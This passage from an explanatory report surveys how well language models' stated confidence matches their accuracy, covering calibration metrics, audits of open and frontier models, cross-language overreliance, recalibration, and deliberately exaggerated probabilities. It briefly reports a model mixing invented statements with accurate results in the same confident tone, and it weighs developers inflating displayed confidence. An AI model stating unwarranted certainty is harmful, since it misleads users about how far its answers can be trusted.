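The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 26 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. Signed overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, shows whether the model was too confident or not confident enough overall, which ECE does not. Here it is 78% − 71% = 7 points, less than the ECE because underconfidence in the 60% answers cancels some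 of the overconfidence in the 90% answers.

AUC measures whether the model is more confident when it is right, which neither earlier measure shows. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model in the example scores only 0.56.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model that always states its own overall accuracy has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though its stated confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Cochinescu found a similar problem with a system that could assert an answer, hedge it or decline to give one. A control version that asserted everything had an ECE of at most 0.035, compared with at least 0.25 for the full system.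 The control's ECE was low only because about 90% of its answers were right and the scoring treated every assertion as 90% confidence. Its AUC was exactly 0.5, which means its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

Cochinescu then compared two ways of deciding how confidently the system should word its answers. The AUC was 0.41 when the wording was based on token probabilities, so wrong answers tended to get more confident wording than right ones. It was 0.66 when the wording was based on agreement across eight repeated answers.

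This is weaker evidence against token probabilities than it seems. The system had rules that made it hedge anything it had inferred or heard from the user, and those answers were mostly right. Without these rules, token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than chance (0.57). The test also covered only 60 facts. After accounting for that, the 95% intervals are 0.30 to 0.57 for token probabilities and 0.45 to 0.89 for agreement, so both include chance.

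Token probabilities and consistency may work best together. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combined measures of the two on three fact-checking datasets. The combination had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than verbalised confidence in both commercial and open models.

### Small models on hard questions

Small open models were the most overconfident in the recent audits. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five of them on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each. They worded the prompts in five ways and asked the models for their confidence after each answer.

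| Model | Right answers | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, verbalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 0.13 | 0.71 |

On average, the models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not fix this. On four easier tasks, however, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and sometimes better. These models' stated confidence was therefore least reliable on the harder questions, where users most needed a warning.

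Some of the variation between audits comes from how they measure calibration. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that normalising the token probabilities differently changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average. With one prompt wording, Mistral-7B also gave almost no readable confidence numbers on three of the five tasks. An audit that drops answers without a readable number can easily miss this failure.

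Asking a model to state its confidence as a number may make it more overconfident. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave the model Qwen3-4B short puzzles, some of which had no certain answer. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. The model should express uncertainty when asked whether the pencil is in the blue box. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it answered in words such as "is" or "might", in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

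The scoring was lenient because any rating below 5 counted as uncertain. Mazzaccara and colleagues also identified 20 features of the model's internal activity that drive words such as "might". Amplifying them corrected 32 of 34 errors in the version with words, but only 1 of 241 in the version with ratings. The features that led the model to hedge in words therefore had almost no effect on its ratings.

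The researchers tested only one small model, without step-by-step reasoning, and other research suggests that larger models and reasoning both reduce overconfidence. The rating prompt also asked for confidence without having the model answer first. The result shows that a model's number can fail to reflect uncertainty that its words would have expressed, but not that words are generally more reliable than numbers.

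### Frontier models

Leading models do better, but not uniformly. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six of them answer 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The models received only the relevant documents in one condition and had to search a larger collection in the other. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and omits a few answers with lower confidence.

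| Model and documents | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, relevant only | 90–100 | 123 | 98.5% | 83% |
| Sol, full collection | 90–100 | 118 | 98.4% | 81% |
| Fable 5, relevant only | 90–100 | 97 | 94.5% | 95% |
| Fable 5, relevant only | 80–89 | 20 | 86.2% | 65% |
| Fable 5, full collection | 90–100 | 81 | 93.5% | 89% |
| Fable 5, full collection | 80–89 | 26 | 85.4% | 65% |

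When Sol had only the relevant documents, it gave every answer a confidence rating in the top range, so its ratings were too high and almost useless for spotting errors. Fable 5's highest ratings were close to calibrated. Answers it rated in the eighties were right much less often than it stated, but a user who knew this could still infer that an answer rated 95 was more likely to be right than one rated 85.

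The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, which makes these models look somewhat more overconfident than they were. Accepting a few obvious equivalents would have changed 46 verdicts across the six models. If those were spread evenly, each model's accuracy would rise by about three points, and most of Sol's gap would remain. A more thorough regrading had a larger effect on another result, reducing the share of wrong answers with stated confidence of at least 80 from 72% to about 50%. With only 41 questions, small differences between models mean little.

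Some models are not confident enough. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) scores, at 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

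Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%. A perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than 0.1875. For example, a model that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25. But no perfectly calibrated model can score worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is clear evidence of miscalibration.

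An average calibration error can hide much larger errors at particular levels of confidence. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 had an expected calibration error of 0.12. Its error was only 0.008 at its highest level of confidence but 0.5 at another level. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% among five commercial models, and the models' use of uncertain language varied greatly with the context.

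These audits mostly score answers to questions rather than judgments of claims. Agarwal and colleagues, however, had a frontier model, Sol, judge claims. Without web search, Sol was right on about 80% of them after recalibration, so this result doesn't show how reliable Sol's original numbers were.

A single confidence number for a long answer also doesn't give the truth probability of any particular claim in it. While preparing the audit, Sánchez found Fable 5 mixing accurate tables of results with invented statements about the study, all in the same confident tone. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by splitting an answer into self-contained claims and estimating the confidence of each.

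### Confident wording in different languages

Overconfidence does more harm when people rely on it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured both overconfidence and reliance in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They had three models answer exam questions with an expression of certainty or uncertainty, and recorded how often the most confidently worded answers were wrong. They also recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages besides English. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

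| Language | Confident answers that were wrong | Confident answers people relied on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7.5% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 8.7% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 11.7% |

The last column estimates how often a confidently worded answer would be both wrong and relied on. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, this estimate ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese. These estimates assume that people rely equally on right and wrong answers, which was unavoidable because participants never saw the answers themselves. In real use, people would reject some wrong answers because they looked implausible.

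Whether people relied too much also depends on how easily they could check the answers. GPT-4o's confident answers in English were right 89% of the time, so relying on two-thirds of them is reasonable if checking takes effort and little is at stake. Relying on that share is harder to defend with the small Llama model, whose confident answers in English were wrong 38% of the time.

Japanese has the highest figure in the table, but GPT-4o worded at most 41% of its Japanese answers confidently, compared with 53% of its German answers. Confidently worded errors that people would rely on make up about 5% of all answers in German and at most 5% in Japanese. Hedging protected Japanese users less than these figures suggest, because the same people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedges are so common in Japanese that they carry less information.

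Models also often don't express their confidence unless asked. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, so an assistant that states no confidence may mislead people as much as one that overstates it.

### When an inflated number meets a cautious reader

A model's overconfidence and a reader's under-response to its stated confidence can partly offset each other. Suppose a model states 90% for claims that are true only 70% of the time. A reader with no other evidence who gives the number half its weight in log-odds ends at 75%, which is only 5 points too high. If the model were calibrated, 90% of the claims would be true, and the same reader's 75% would be 15 points too low. The table shows the results for different weights, including those estimated for the fact-checkers (0.8) and the radiologists (0.26).

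| Weight on the number | Belief after "90%" | Error if 90% are true | Error if 70% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | +20 points |
| 0.8 | 85% | −5 points | +15 points |
| 0.5 | 75% | −15 points | +5 points |
| 0.26 | 64% | −26 points | −6 points |

So under-response offers useful protection only if it is fairly strong. The fact-checkers' weight would remove just a quarter of the error. Their overconfidence in their own evidence would help in some cases and hurt in others. If their evidence ran 4 to 1 against the claim, they would end at 39%, close to the correct 37%. If it ran 4 to 1 in favour, they would end at 98% instead of 90%. (Both figures assume that half of such claims are true and that the evidence is independent of the model's.)

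The two errors cancel only by chance, because a reader who applies the same discount to every model will overcorrect for some and undercorrect for others. A reader who halves the log-odds would turn Sol's typical 98.5% into 89% and Fable 5's 94.5% into 81%. They would trust Sol's answers more, even though in Sánchez's audit Sol was right on 83% of such answers and Fable 5 on 95%. With an underconfident model such as Opus 4.6, the errors add. If a model states 70% for claims that are true 80% of the time, the same reader would give them a 60% chance of being true.

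### Correcting the number

Developers can fix overconfidence by checking a sample of claims and adjusting the model's numbers to match, as Agarwal and colleagues did by sorting GPT-4o's scores into bins. An alternative called Platt scaling fits a simple formula:

new log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds.

Participants in Li and Steyvers's dot-counting task learned to make the same type of correction in their heads. A simpler method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a single constant. A constant of about 2.6 turns 90% into 70%.

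Recalibration can make beliefs less accurate among people who have already learned to discount the stated confidence. The reader who took an inflated 90% to mean 75% would take a corrected 70% to mean 60%, so their error would grow from 5 points to 10. Developers therefore need to tell users when they correct the numbers.

Recalibration also cannot add information. Correcting Sol's answers in Sánchez's audit would turn nearly all of them into about 83%, which is accurate on average but doesn't help users find the wrong ones. Rewording has the same limit. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used three different measures of confidence to identify models' least confident answers, then reworded those answers to sound uncertain. This did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, because the models' confidence often did not reflect whether they were wrong.

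A correction may also work only for the type of task it was based on. Fable 5's highest ratings were right 95% of the time when it was given the relevant documents but 89% of the time when it had to search for them. For the small models, the difference between hard and easy tasks was much larger. Agarwal and colleagues suggest updating the correction as the claims change, which works if they change slowly and someone keeps checking new ones.

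With coarse levels, that checking requires fewer statements. Agarwal and colleagues had an average of about 210 statements in each of their 200 bins. Three levels with that many statements each would require checking about 630 statements instead of 42,000. Their fact-checkers were as accurate with three possible numbers as with the full range. Coarse levels also avoid suggesting more precision than the model has, a risk that Ulmer and colleagues see in machine-stated numbers. For Fable 5, two levels, meaning 95% and 65%, would keep most of the useful information in its ratings. For Sol, no choice of levels would help much, because nearly all its ratings were the same.

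### Exaggerating on purpose

If people give a stated probability too little weight, a developer could display a more extreme one, which an overconfident model already does without any adjustment. Someone who halves the stated log-odds would have to see 94% to end up believing 80%.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much deliberate exaggeration could improve people's accuracy in their experiment, although no participants saw exaggerated numbers. If people kept responding to each number as they did when it was calibrated, the best policy would be to display 100% whenever the calibrated figure was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. People would then judge 74.7% of statements correctly, compared with 73.5% with calibrated numbers.

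But people might learn what the exaggerated numbers mean. Their accuracy would then fall to 73.3%, slightly lower than with honest numbers, because they could no longer tell a claim with a 75% chance of being true from one with a 99% chance. If the AI instead judged the claims it is confident about and people saw honest numbers for the rest, accuracy would be 75.1%, which is higher than exaggerated numbers achieve even before people notice the exaggeration.

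How soon people would notice the exaggeration depends on whether they find out the right answers. A single false claim is enough to show that "100%" is wrong, and a quarter of the claims at the 75% cut-off would be false. But people who ask an assistant about a social media post seldom get that feedback, and without it, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments failed to learn which assistants to distrust. The exaggeration might therefore keep working for a long time, leaving users misinformed about how much the assistant knows.

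Exaggerating the stated probability would also mislead the people who trust the assistant most. Someone who takes the displayed 94% at face value ends up 14 points too high. A developer who tunes the exaggeration to the average user cannot avoid this, because people differ widely in how much weight they give an AI.

Ulmer and colleagues write that in human conversation, speakers may overstate their confidence when they care more about persuading the listener than about being accurate, and listeners protect themselves by being cautious. They cite research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged held up better.
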